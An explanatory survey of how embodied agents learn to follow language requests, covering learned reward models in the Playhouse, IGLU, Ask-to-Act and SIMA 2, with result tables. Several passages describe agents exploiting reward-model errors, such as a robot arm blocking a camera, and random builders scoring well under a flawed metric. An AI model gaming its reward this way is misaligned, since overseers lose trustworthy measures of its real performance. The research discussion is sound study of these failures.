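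The rewards in the table add up to 3.0, the difference between the last utility and the first. Dropping the duck and picking it up again adds nothing to the total. An agent that received +1 for every pick-up, with no penalty for dropping the duck, could collect rewards indefinitely by repeating the two actions. Using the change in utility as the reward removes this incentive as long as the utility returns to its old level each time. The model does not guarantee this, because the utility depends on the whole history and comes from a network that can make mistakes.

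The researchers also tried a reward model that predicted the raters' marks directly and gave the agent a reward of +1 or −1 for each predicted mark. Agents trained with this model did better than the imitation agent but significantly worse than those trained on changes in utility.

### Swapped instructions as extra failures

A reward model could learn a shortcut from the marks. Picking something up and carrying it somewhere usually indicates progress, whatever the request, so the model might reward purposeful movement and make little use of the words.

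To counter this kind of error, Abramson and colleagues created artificial failures. For each episode, with a probability of 0.33, the training program either replaced the setter's request with one from another episode or replaced the solver's spoken answer with a different one. A recording in which the solver puts the duck on the shelf then becomes an example of failing to "count bananas in pantry room". Żołna and colleagues had used the same technique in BabyAI.

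Free requests can overlap, as "Bring me two tissue rolls" and "Bring me 2 tissue rolls from pantry to living room" do in the later test set. But the researchers say that swapping the request "almost always" made the behaviour wrong, which is plausible in a house with so many possible tasks. Requests would overlap more often for a household robot that hears the same few every day.

### Practising on recorded requests

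Reinforcement learning needs far more episodes than people can take part in, so the researchers used setter replay. In this method, the simulator recreates the starting arrangement of a recorded episode and repeats the human setter's movements and messages exactly, while the agent acts freely as the solver. The reward model scores what the agent does.

The agent starts with the weights of the imitation agent and keeps copying human recordings alongside reinforcement learning, which limits how far it can move away from human behaviour in search of reward. Its total learned reward rose throughout training and rose about as much on held-out episodes, so the agent had not merely memorised particular requests. But a rising learned reward could also mean the agent was getting better at exploiting the reward model's errors, and only an independent judgement can distinguish that from real improvement.

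### The Standardised Test Suite

People who talk to the agent live judge it best, but each of them makes different requests, so two agents never face the same test. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Standardised Test Suite to make comparisons fairer. For each scenario, the simulator replays a recorded interaction up to and including the request, then gives the agent control. Human raters later watch what the agent did and label it a success or a failure.

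Across a range of agents, the suite's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with success in live interactions, where 1 would mean both methods ranked the agents identically. The scripted tasks and the training losses give quicker results but matched live success less well. The suite cannot test a conversation because the setter does nothing after the agent takes over.

The reward study used 162 scenarios, chosen at random from episodes in which people had tried to give the agent difficult requests. Each agent attempted every scenario ten times, producing 1,620 recordings for people to rate. More recent work tries to automate such ratings. For example, *PlaySuite* (2026) uses a video-language model to judge progress in more than 5,000 games.

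### Programmed rewards against human requests

The reward study directly compares the two ways of training that divide this field. Abramson and colleagues trained one agent by reinforcement learning on the six scripted tasks, with the programmed rewards, and another on recorded human requests, with the learned reward. They then tested both agents on the scripted tasks and the 162 human scenarios.

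The agent with programmed rewards performed well on the six tasks it had practised but poorly on the human scenarios. The agent with the learned reward did significantly better on the human scenarios than the imitation agent it had started from. It also beat an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters, so a larger network alone would not have produced the gain.

The learned reward also helped on the scripted tasks, although the agent never received their programmed rewards. On "Put the X next to the Y", the imitation agent stopped improving after about 700,000 training updates, and reinforcement learning on the learned reward roughly doubled its success rate. So what the agent learned from human judgement carried over to template instructions, but the other agent, trained on template instructions, showed no such transfer to people's requests.

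This is the clearest evidence so far that success on a scripted benchmark can be a poor guide to success with human requests. SHIFTT had shown a gap in performance between template instructions and human sentences that asked for the same small set of actions. In the Playhouse, people also asked agents to build towers, arrange objects in rows and triangles, hit objects with other objects, and do things that no scripted task included.

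That wider range also makes the result harder to explain. The two agents differed in their reward, the wording of their instructions and the variety of tasks they practised. Abramson and colleagues suggest that the agent with programmed rewards could not generalise to the variety of human interactions, but their comparison doesn't show how much of that failure was due to the reward. Training an agent on the six template tasks with the learned reward would help to separate these effects. If that agent also did poorly with people, the narrow practice would be the main cause.

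The distinction has limited importance for a designer because nobody could write a programmed reward for all the requests in the recordings. Choosing programmed rewards would also have meant a narrower set of tasks.

### Live requests

In the final test, people gave the agents about 3.5 requests or questions per live five-minute episode and reported whether each interaction had succeeded. The agent trained on the learned reward succeeded 89 per cent of the time, about 93 per cent of the human rate, which implies that people in the solver's role succeeded about 96 per cent of the time. The agent also finished faster than the imitation agent. Reinforcement learning improved results more on instructions than on questions.

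The 89 per cent is higher than SHIFTT's 70 per cent on human sentences, but the two tests are not comparable. A setter in the Playhouse can see the house, ask for something that is possible there and accept any reasonable interpretation. SHIFTT's annotators never saw the agent's room, and its code counted only one object on one destination as a success. The Playhouse score is therefore a better measure of how well the agent would serve a person in that house than of whether it can handle a particular wording.

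The test houses had new arrangements, but the same generator produced them from the same kinds of rooms and objects. The researchers used new requests but did not hold out particular words or a whole world from training. The 89 per cent success rate in the Playhouse therefore does not indicate how the agent would do in a different game or a real home.

### Recorded speakers cannot answer

In setter replay, the setter is a recording and cannot reply to the agent during reinforcement learning, a weakness that Abramson and colleagues acknowledge. If the setter says "Put the ball in the box" and there are two balls, the solver can sensibly ask, "The white or the red one?" The raters' guidance counts this question as progress, but the agent gets no answer, so it can't learn what to do with one. Later work that trains agents to ask clarifying questions needs a speaker who responds.

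The researchers also tested a second agent, trained to imitate human setters, in place of the recordings. It could produce new requests and react to the solver. Solvers trained with this artificial setter did as well as those trained with recordings in live tests and on an easier set of test scenarios, but worse on the 162 difficult scenarios. A useful setter has to make coherent, possible and varied requests, and an agent that imitates ordinary requests may provide too little practice on hard ones.

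### Raters judge the next step

Raters mark progress and mistakes as they see them, and the model weights each mark equally. This favours steps that look good at the time. Suppose a setter wants a tower with a book at the bottom, and the agent has already stacked three other objects. It must take them apart to put the book underneath, but raters may usually have marked dismantling a tower as a mistake, so an agent trained on their marks might not do this. Abramson and colleagues warn of this short-sightedness and suggest collecting judgements over longer interactions, though these would provide fewer rewards to learn from.

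The training settings make the agent depend heavily on the intermediate marks. The discount factor is 0.96, so a reward 17 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. If each step is one decision, and the agent makes 3.75 decisions per second, 17 steps take less than five seconds. An average request in the 2021 recordings took 39 seconds, so a reward given only at the end would hardly affect the agent's first moves.

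### Repeated feedback on building towers

A reward model learns from behaviour that people have rated. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that the earlier agent never did, and the reward model has to predict how people would rate them. Some of these predictions will be false positives, and reinforcement learning will steer the agent towards them. Xu and Denil's robot arm exploited such an error when it learned to block the camera. Abramson and colleagues say that a reward model's judgements are useful only "in the neighbourhood of the current policy".

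Their remedy is to collect new judgements as the agent changes. They tried this on requests to build towers. In the first round, people asked the imitation agent to build towers in 55,000 episodes, choosing which objects to use and where. Raters marked the episodes, and the researchers trained a reward model and then a new agent. In the second round, people made requests of this new agent in another 66,000 episodes. The researchers added the new marks to the old ones, updated the reward model and trained the next agent.

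DeepMind gives these success rates on a separate set of tower-building scenarios, with human raters as judges:

| Solver | Success rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Imitation agent | 28 |
| Agent after the first round | 57 |
| Agent after the second round | 72 |
| People | 61 |

The second round raised success by 15 points and took the agent past the average human player. Fresh judgements of the improved agent may well explain the gain, but the second reward model was also trained on more than twice as much data. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to collect another 66,000 episodes from the original imitation agent and train on those instead. Human players succeeded only 61 per cent of the time, so an agent can beat them without building towers reliably.

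If the episodes lasted five minutes, like the others in the study, the remedy's two rounds took about 10,000 hours of play for one type of request, not counting the time spent rating them. The researchers present the remedy as a first step and did not repeat the cycle for the full range of requests.

### Judging unfamiliar agents and unfamiliar tasks

Whether a learned judge needs fresh data depends on whether the agent or the task has changed. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) tested the two kinds of change separately. They used recordings from the same kind of simulated house and trained two models to decide whether an episode had succeeded. The first was a network designed for the Standardised Test Suite. The second was Flamingo, a vision-language model pretrained on images and text, which they trained further on questions such as "Did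 the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?"

The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and on failures. Guessing scores 50 per cent. People score about 88 per cent because raters sometimes disagree.

| Test episodes | Purpose-built model | Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| New episodes like those in training | 80.6 | 83.4 |
| New agents, familiar tasks | 85.4 | 85.0 |
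| New agents, new tasks | 49.9 | 59.3 |

Both models performed well on agents they had not seen before. This is encouraging, but the agents in the test had not been trained to score well on these models, so they lacked the reason to seek out the models' mistakes that an agent has when it uses a model as its reward.

The new tasks involved words missing from the training requests, such as "hit", "train engine" or "square". Training had included arranging objects in an arc or a triangle, but not in a square. The purpose-built model did no better than chance on these tasks, despite having trained on 546,887 episodes. Pretraining helped Flamingo, much as BERT's pretraining had helped SHIFTT's agents with synonyms, but it raised accuracy by only about nine points. At that accuracy, a reward would be wrong about four times in ten when successes and failures are equally common.

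Real video was no easier. After further training on first-person recordings of people doing everyday tasks, Flamingo reached 99 per cent balanced accuracy on the training clips but 62 per cent on clips from new videos.

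## IGLU and Ask-to-Act: requests that leave the goal unclear

Even a perfect judge of video cannot tell which outcome the speaker wanted when the words and the scene together leave the goal unclear. Suppose a home contains two red cups, two green ones and a white one. Five outcomes fit the request "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table", but the speaker may want only one of them. This problem is different from varied wording, because an agent that knows every synonym for "cup" and tolerates every spelling mistake still has to guess.

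A request can have many correct outcomes without being ambiguous. AGILE's agents could build a "snake" anywhere on the grid, because any snake would do. The request for the cup is ambiguous because the speaker would accept only some of the states that fit the words. In the first section's notation, the states that fit instruction c form the set Γ(c). Code that tests only for Γ(c) would reward the agent for bringing the wrong cup, so it also needs a record of which cup the speaker meant. The designer of a simulator can choose a cup in advance and store that choice, but an agent that can't ask will then succeed only one time in five if every cup is equally likely.

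### IGLU: instructions for building with blocks

IGLU (Interactive Grounded Language Understanding) was a competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2021 and 2022. One player, the architect, tells another, the builder, what to build in a simplified version of Minecraft. The building zone measures 11 × 11 × 9 cells, and the blocks come in six colours. The competing agents play the builder. They have a first-person view of 64 × 64 pixels and can move, place blocks and break them.

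Kiseleva, Li and colleagues (2022) report on IGLU's first year in *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment*. They started with 509 conversations that other researchers had recorded and added 47 games between online workers. Of the 871 messages in the new games, 126 were questions from the builder. Half of the games took about an hour or more, so the organisers simplified the procedure for the second year.

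*IDAT* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes the larger set that resulted. A worker started from a half-finished structure, built whatever they liked for one minute, and wrote an instruction for repeating what they had done. Another worker either followed the instruction or marked it as unclear and typed a question. The set contains 8,136 instructions, averaging 18 words, of which the second worker marked 1,056 (13 per cent) as unclear. Because the first worker had already built the structure, the goal is recorded even when the instruction is unclear.

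Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Transforming Human-Centered AI Collaboration*, give examples of the four most common gaps:

| What is missing | Instruction | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Place four blocks to the east of the highest block horizontally | Which color blocks? |
| Position | break three blue blocks and place two green ones | Where do I place two green ones? |
| Number | Built yellow blocks across the north | How many yellow blocks should be built? |
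| Which blocks to change | Destroy the 3 stacked red blocks on the east side | Which three of the four stacked red blocks? (shortened) |

The last instruction would be clear if the stack had three blocks instead of four, so a program can't tell from the sentence alone whether such an instruction is clear. People also disagree about which instructions are clear. When three annotators reassessed 100 of the instructions, their agreement was only "fair" on a standard scale.

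### A reward for overlap with the target

The 2021 reward compared the agent's structure with the target in every position and rotation and used the best overlap. The reward was +2 for an action that increased this overlap and −2 for one that reduced it. It was −1 for placing a block that didn't help and +1 for removing such a block. The reward therefore didn't depend on where the architect wanted the structure, but the blocks still had to match the recorded colours, even when the instruction didn't mention them.

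The organisers' own reinforcement learning agents each trained on a single structure, so they did not need to understand instructions. The simplest agents could build little more than a five-block L shape. A better one placed about 12 of 18 blocks correctly after 20 million steps.

The winning entry barely used reinforcement learning or language. It picked out the colours mentioned in the conversation and then acted at random, usually with blocks of those colours. It scored 0.365 out of 1 for completion, while the second-placed agent, which predicted the target from the conversation and had a trained policy, scored 0.34. Three human judges compared videos of the two agents and gave the winner 88 per cent of their votes. But they only had to say which agent did better, so their votes don't show that either agent followed the instructions.

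In their plan for the second year, Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues (2022), in *IGLU 2022*, acknowledged a flaw in the scoring. The 2021 metric had counted the best moment of each episode, which favoured random behaviour, since a random builder may briefly come close to the target. The new metric looked only at the end of the episode:

F1 = 2 × correct changes / (changes the agent made + changes the target requires),

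where a change means adding or removing a block. If the target requires four new blocks and the agent places six, three of them correctly, F1 is 6/10 = 0.6.

*Learning to Solve Voxel Building Embodied Tasks* (Skrynnik, Volovikova and colleagues, 2022) describes that year's baseline. A language model translates the instruction into a list of blocks and positions, a fixed rule orders the list, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning places or removes one block at a time. On public competition data, the whole system had an F1 of 0.204. Replacing the policy with a perfect builder raised this only to 0.270, so most errors came from choosing the wrong blocks rather than placing them badly. The language model received only the last few instructions and its own answers to them, not the current structure, so even "the highest block" could be ambiguous, though it is clear to anyone looking at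 the scene.

The table shows the competition's test-set results, as published in *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment* (Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues, 2023). That paper has the same main title as the report on the 2021 competition. The last column comes from live games that Mohanty and colleagues organised, in which a person played the architect with two different agents, using the same target structure, and chose the better agent.

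| Agent | F1 | Live comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Brain Agent (first place) | 0.254 | 17 of 30 |
| MHB-Pegasus (second place) | 0.178 | 13 of 32 |
| MHB-Tuned (third place) | 0.156 | – |
| Baseline | 0.150 | 15 of 28 |

The winner used reinforcement learning from start to finish, with a frozen language model encoding the instructions, as in SHIFTT. Mohanty and colleagues see some agreement between F1 and human preference, but the evidence is weak. People preferred the baseline to the second-placed agent in 9 of 15 games, although the baseline had a lower F1. With 45 comparisons in total, any of the differences in preference could be due to chance.

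The participants' comments are more informative. None of the agents completed the tasks, and some ended their turn without doing anything. The winning agent once built three blue blocks in the wrong direction, and when the participant asked it to fix them, it began placing and breaking blocks at random. Participants also complained that agents ignored the location they had named, a mistake that the scoring code does not penalize.

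### Deciding when to ask

In a separate 2022 contest on unclear instructions, programs first had to predict which instructions the second worker had marked as unclear. The three winning teams had F1 scores between 0.751 and 0.766, compared with 0.732 for the baseline. Annotators often disagree about clarity, so a perfect score would partly require predicting the opinion of whoever labeled each instruction.

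The programs then had to rank a pool of questions written by people, ideally putting the worker's question at the top. The score was the average of 1/rank for that question, so a program that always put it second would get 0.5. The winner scored 0.596 and the baseline 0.341.

The organisers hoped to combine the two contests into one agent that asks questions and then builds. In the competition, however, the programs that chose questions never received answers, and the building agents didn't ask any questions. IGLU therefore provides good data on what people find unclear, but it doesn't show whether asking questions leads to better building.

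### Ask-to-Act: a reward for useful questions

*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained one agent to do both. In its task, Ask-to-Act, a simulated robot receives a template instruction like the one about the cup, and a program has secretly chosen one object as the goal. The robot has to search the home with its camera, find out which object the user wants and take it to the right place. Like LLaRP, it chooses among ready-made skills, of which it has 116.

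At any step, the robot can ask a question instead of acting. It chooses from three question patterns, which ask whether the object has a certain colour and type, is in a certain place, or is a certain size. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, simulates the user and answers yes or no based on a text description of the whole home and the identity of the chosen object. Before training, Llama 3 also lists the subgoals of each task and the question sequences that would identify the object most efficiently.

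The agent's reward at each step is

r = 10 × success + 2.5 × subgoal + q − 0.05 × over budget − 0.01,

where "success", "subgoal" and "over budget" are each 1 if they apply at that step and 0 otherwise. If the task requires at least K questions, each useful question earns q = 1/K, up to a total of 1. By default the budget is also K.

Suppose that red, blue, yellow and green cups stand on one table, the user wants the green one, and K is 3. The agent first asks "Is it the red cup?" and earns a third of a point, although the answer is no, because the question rules out a candidate. It then asks "Is it on the table?" and earns nothing, because all four cups are there. It earns another third for "Is it the blue cup?" and the last third for "Is it the yellow cup?", but loses 0.05 for the yellow-cup question because it is the fourth. The agent can now infer that the user wants the green cup.

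This reward relies on the simulator's exact state as much as BabyAI's verifier does. A language model replaces some of the hand-written code, but it judges the agent's questions using a complete list of objects and a known goal, which a robot in a real home would not have.

### What the agent learned

The agent is a vision-language model with half a billion parameters, trained for 50 million steps. Ramrakhya and colleagues compared it with the same model trained to imitate about 40,000 generated examples, and with GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model with no training on the task. Some versions of GPT-4o received a text description of the home instead of images. The "question ratio" is the number of questions asked divided by the minimum needed.

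| Agent | New homes: success (per cent) | Question ratio | Harder requests: success (per cent) | Question ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full description | 56.1 | 3.2 | 47.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o, full description and worked examples | 96.2 | 2.3 | 94.7 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o, partial description and worked examples | 61.8 | 3.2 | 49.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o, camera images | 25.2 | 1.9 | 19.8 | 1.1 |
| Small model, imitation | 48.2 | 1.5 | 34.1 | 0.8 |
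| Small model, reinforcement learning | 89.8 | 2.6 | 65.2 | 2.5 |

One test used new homes with familiar kinds of object. The other also used new homes, but its requests required more questions than any in training, for example because there were four candidates instead of two. Reinforcement learning nearly doubled the success rate of imitation in both tests, but the agent's success rate was still about 25 points lower on the harder requests. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 96.2 to 61.8 per cent when it no longer had the full description, which shows that much of the difficulty lies in finding the candidates.

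The trained agent asks far more questions than it needs to. A ratio of 2.5 means that it asks five when two would be enough. The reward probably encourages this. Each extra question subtracts 0.06 from the reward, including the penalty for the step, while success adds 10. Ignoring the discount for delay, an extra question therefore increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.6 percentage points. Agents trained with larger budgets asked more questions and succeeded more often.

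Ramrakhya and colleagues also removed parts of the reward. An agent rewarded only for completing the task never succeeded, presumably because it never reached the reward by chance. Fu and colleagues found the same problem in simulated homes. An agent rewarded for subgoals but not for questions succeeded 34.9 per cent of the time in new homes, slightly less often than a program that picked a candidate at random and moved it perfectly (37.3 per cent). The agent asked 3.8 times as many questions as necessary, so it had learned to ask without learning to use the answers.

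### Looking, asking and guessing

In 2026, capable agents still had trouble with unclear requests. In *AmbiBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate phones, one agent completed 65.2 per cent of tasks with detailed instructions and none with ambiguous ones. That agent could not ask questions, and weaker agents that could did better on the ambiguous tasks. *VagueBench* (2026) reports that agents given vague household instructions usually follow the outline of the task but get important details wrong, such as where to do something.

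A success rate can hide this problem when an agent guesses correctly. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that use websites while receiving first-person video of what the user sees. Four models completed 78 of 112 runs with unclear requests, according to a check of the final state. In 69 of those 78 successes, the agent had chosen an item while at least two were still plausible. It had received a clarifying answer in only three. Blind guessing would be right at most half the time, so the intended item was probably often the more obvious choice. A reward based on this check would teach an agent to guess the obvious item, which would fail users who wanted something else.

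Asking isn't always the right response either. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) lets a robot choose between looking again, asking the user and committing to an object. If a box hides some of the cups, another camera view can reveal them. The robot needs to ask only when it doesn't know which cup the user prefers, since no view can show that. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) makes asking one of the tools available to a robot's language model and stores the answers in a memory as lasting preferences, so the robot doesn't repeat its questions.

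Researchers usually compare possible questions by information gain, the average amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty. With the two red, two green and one white cup, all equally likely, identifying the right one takes 2.32 bits. "Is it green?" provides 0.97 bits and "What colour is it?" provides 1.52. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) argue that a robot should also consider how easily a person can answer, because a difficult question may lead to a wrong or uncertain reply and then to more questions.

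### Do simulated users answer like people?

The user in Ask-to-Act always replies, never loses patience and has a complete description of the home. If real users are less helpful, the agent's 89.8 per cent may overstate how well it would serve them.

Comparisons on other tasks support this objection. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares real customers with language models that play customers. Only 1 per cent of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of real customers' messages, and 49 per cent were polite, compared with 15.3 per cent for real customers. Simulated customers also tended to give more specific information, so the agent had less ambiguity to resolve. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports a large gap between real users and 24 simulated users in coding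 and writing tasks.

These findings apply only partly to Ask-to-Act, where yes-or-no answers leave no room for politeness or extra detail. Mistakes matter more there. If a person answers each question correctly 90 per cent of the time and the agent needs three correct answers, it will identify the right object only about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). An agent could reduce these errors by checking doubtful answers, but training with a user who is always right does not reward checking. Some of the questions also lack a definite answer. Two people may disagree about whether a bowl counts as "large", but the simulated user can look it up.

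Ramrakhya and colleagues did not test their agent with people. IGLU's live games involved people, but its agents couldn't ask them questions. A direct test would let people choose an object in the Ask-to-Act homes, word the request themselves and answer the trained agent's questions. It should record both the success rate and how often people give up, since a person who wants a cup may not be willing to answer five questions about it.

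## SIMA 2: instructions in commercial game worlds

Researchers built the Playhouse and the Ask-to-Act homes for experiments, so a program can look up every object in them. Commercial video games have richer worlds but usually don't allow this. If a player asks a companion to pile up some rocks as a marker, nothing in the game records whether the pile is there.

Google DeepMind's SIMA project (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) trains a single agent to follow typed requests in many such games. SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, sees the same screen as a human player and uses the same keyboard and mouse. It learned mainly from recorded human play and programmed rewards, and only its last experiments used a learned reward.

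### MineDojo and a reward learned from YouTube

*MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) made an early attempt to learn a reward for a commercial game, Minecraft. It collected thousands of tasks. Code can check the "programmatic" ones, such as harvesting a resource, but not the "creative" ones. To score the creative tasks, *MineDojo* trained a reward model called MineCLIP on YouTube videos of the game. MineCLIP gives a higher reward the better a stretch of video matches the request. Players had already published the training videos, so nobody had to mark progress and mistakes, whereas the Playhouse needed raters to do this.

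Fan and colleagues report that MineCLIP agrees well with human evaluation. But a video can match a request without showing that the agent completed it. For example, a clip of an agent standing next to a cow may match "milk the cow" quite well.

### SIMA 1 and its limited vocabulary

The first SIMA agent, which *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* introduced in 2024, learned only by imitation. Its training data came from research environments, including the Playhouse, and from commercial games such as Goat Simulator 3, in which the player is a goat that can headbutt things and drive, and Valheim, a survival game inspired by Norse mythology. Most of the agent's instructions took less than about ten seconds to carry out.

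SIMA 1 used pretrained networks for vision but learned its language encoder from scratch. Its vocabulary was therefore limited to the words in the annotations on its recorded gameplay, much like that of the word-level encoder in SHIFTT.

An agent that imitates people can also learn to ignore its instructions, because the scene often suggests what to do. If there is a carrot on a cutting board next to a knife, cutting the carrot is a good guess. To give the words more influence, the researchers used a method called classifier-free guidance. The policy scores each possible action twice, with and without the instruction, and the agent acts on

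score = s_with + λ(s_with − s_without),

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the instruction is "jump". With the instruction, cutting the carrot scores 2.2 and jumping 2.0, so the agent would cut the carrot. Without it, cutting scores 2.5 and jumping only 0.5. With λ = 1, the corrected scores are 1.9 for cutting and 3.5 for jumping, and the agent jumps.

The researchers also trained a version of the agent that never received instructions. On a set of tasks in No Man's Sky, a space exploration game, this version succeeded 11 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for SIMA 1 and 60 per cent for experienced players. The players scored so low partly because the judges failed anyone who did something irrelevant first, such as opening the starship menu when told to "recharge the mining beam".

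### From screen to keyboard

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) rebuilt the agent around Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's Gemini model. The agent receives only 720p video frames of the screen from the game, each with about 133 times as many pixels as the Playhouse agent's images.

SIMA 2 outputs text in a fixed format. A program converts part of this text into key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements. The rest can be a message to the user or reasoning that the agent writes before it acts. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", SIMA 2 first wrote that this must be the red house down the street, then walked there.

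Unlike LLaRP and the Ask-to-Act robot, SIMA 2 has no ready-made skills such as `pick(apple)`. To pick up an object, it has to walk over, point the camera and press the right key, and the game doesn't pause while the agent decides. The SIMA Team chose Flash-Lite for its speed, although the larger Gemini Pro is better at reasoning.

### Training on human play and programmed checks

The first stage of training was imitation, mostly of recorded human play. Some recordings came from pairs of players, with a setter giving live instructions to a solver, as in the Playhouse. Others came from people who played alone and described their actions afterwards. These descriptions are easier to collect, but they may not match what the player was trying to do, because the player wasn't following them.

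Recorded play contains no reasoning and little conversation, so the SIMA Team had Gemini Pro write reasoning and dialogue to fit a small number of good recordings. The team also mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary training data so that the agent would keep its general abilities.

The second stage was reinforcement learning with programmed rewards. Each task consisted of a saved game, an instruction and a function that checks for success. The SIMA Team got these tasks in two ways:

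- Participants started from random points in a game, looked around and suggested things to do there.
- A program ran the checking functions over recordings of human play. Where it found a completed goal, it paired the goal with a nearby game state.

The team then removed tasks that a person could not finish within the time limit. The agent also earned rewards for correctly answering questions about what it saw.

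In commercial games, a check usually has to rely on the screen. Many games display a message when the player collects something or enters an area, which text-recognition software can detect. Other checks use the colours of pixels or the keys the agent pressed. These checks cover "collect wood" in a game that displays a message when the player collects it, but not the pile of rocks. Participants could suggest any task, but only those with a check could be used for reinforcement learning.

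An agent can also trigger an on-screen message by accident. The SIMA Team therefore required the text to stay visible for several seconds in some test tasks, and in others limited how many actions the agent could take after finishing. Under this limit, an agent fails if it keeps pressing keys because it hasn't detected that the task is done.

### Success in familiar games

The main tests used games from training but started from saved states that were not in the training data. The SIMA Team scored some tasks with code. For others, five people rated each video, which allowed the team to include tasks whose success is hard to check with code.

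SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 under both kinds of judgement. The SIMA Team shows the averages only in charts, but press reports give approximate figures. Particle.news' *DeepMind Unveils SIMA 2, a Gemini-Powered Agent* reports success rates of about 65 per cent for SIMA 2 and 31 per cent for SIMA 1, and All Global News' *Google SIMA 2 Agent* reports 71 per cent for people. SIMA 1's score can't be compared with its earlier results because the new tests are harder.

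The gap between SIMA 2 and people is small partly because of time limits. Some tasks allowed only three seconds, and human players lost time to inattention, network delay and awkward menus. They did better without the limit. SIMA 2 came closest to people at interacting with things and managing objects. It was further behind at gathering resources and at combat, which includes hunting. To catch a deer in Valheim, for example, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and strike quickly.

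SIMA 2 has a different base model from SIMA 1 and added reinforcement learning, but the SIMA Team gives game results only for the finished agent, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the improvement. The team also reports no results for a version of SIMA 2 without instructions, so there is no equivalent of the 11 per cent baseline from No Man's Sky.

### Games held out from training

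The SIMA Team also tested the agent in two games it had not been trained on: ASKA, a Viking survival game in which the player builds a village, and Minecraft, using 50 of MineDojo's programmatic tasks. SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in each game. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50 types of task, while SIMA 1 completed two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider.

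The figure of 26 out of 50 counts the types of task SIMA 2 completed, not the share of its attempts that succeeded. The agent attempted each type from 15 different starting conditions. If one success is enough for a type to count, an agent that succeeded in just 5 per cent of its attempts would complete a given type with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54, and so would complete about 27 of the 50 types. SIMA 2's true success rate was higher than 5 per cent, but well below 52 per cent (26 out of 50).

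For comparison, the SIMA Team recruited people who played video games but had never played Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, they succeeded on about 19 per cent of 16 Minecraft tasks and 32 per cent of 25 ASKA tasks. The team counted only first attempts because people learned the basics of a game within two or three tasks. It concludes that SIMA 2's initial performance in a new game is approaching a newcomer's, but warns against overinterpreting the comparison. People tended to run out of time, and the agent to search in the wrong places.

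Minecraft was not one of SIMA 2's training games, but the internet has a lot of text and pictures about it, and Gemini had learned from such material. ASKA has been available only since June 2024, so it is a better test of an unfamiliar world.

The SIMA Team also tested SIMA 2 in The Gunk, an adventure game in which the player cleans up a planet with a suction tool. With a person giving instructions, SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes. It inferred from the on-screen words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" that it had to hold down the mouse button. This was a single demonstration with no reported success rate.

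### Knowing the words but not the controls

To see whether Gemini could play without training on games, the SIMA Team gave the original models the programmed tests from the ten training environments. Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2 per cent of the time and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0 per cent, even after considerable work on the prompts.

These models know far more language than SIMA 1, yet SIMA 1 was much more successful. Understanding a request is evidently not enough to carry it out with a keyboard and mouse. A model can know what "equip the hammer" means and still open the wrong menu or miss the icon. The SIMA Team concludes that models don't gain this skill from pretraining on text and images and have to learn it separately. The two figures don't show which part was hardest, since an attempt could fail because of poor aim, slow reactions, a misjudged distance or badly formatted output.

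NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* quotes the games researcher Julian Togelius, who calls real-time play from visual input alone "hard mode". A Minecraft experiment from October 2026 did not require this. According to Claudel (2026), in *Des agents IA de Google DeepMind ont bouclé Minecraft en 27 heures*, four agents based on Gemini 4 Argon defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, without seeing the screen or pressing a key. They played on easy mode for 27 hours and died 605 times. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* reports that they wrote 2,783 programs to do it. Gemini 4 is also much newer than the models in the SIMA Team's test, so the different controls explain only part of the contrast. The experiment tested one long goal rather than a variety of requests from people.

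SIMA 2 lost some of its other abilities when it learned to act. It scored 8 per cent lower than the original Flash-Lite model on a coding benchmark, 15 per cent lower in mathematics and 20 per cent lower in science. The SIMA Team describes the loss as minor. None of these benchmarks measures whether the agent still understands different wordings of a request, an ability that many robot policies partly lose when they learn to act.

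### Which instructions the tests covered

SIMA 2 can follow many kinds of instruction, but the SIMA Team measured success on only some of them. In the table, "demonstration" means the team describes or shows examples without giving a success rate.

| Kind of instruction | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short command | Lick a tire | Success rates |
| Several commands, each given when the last is done | – | Part of the success rates |
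| Indirect description | The house "colored like a ripe tomato" | Demonstration |
| Several steps in one request | Directions to an upstairs room, then an object to fetch | Demonstration |
| Request for information | Find out what some egg-shaped objects are made of | Demonstration |
| Another language | French, German or Mandarin Chinese | Demonstration |
| Emoji | An axe and a tree | Demonstration |
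| Sketch | A drawing of a tree, with a request to find one | Demonstration |

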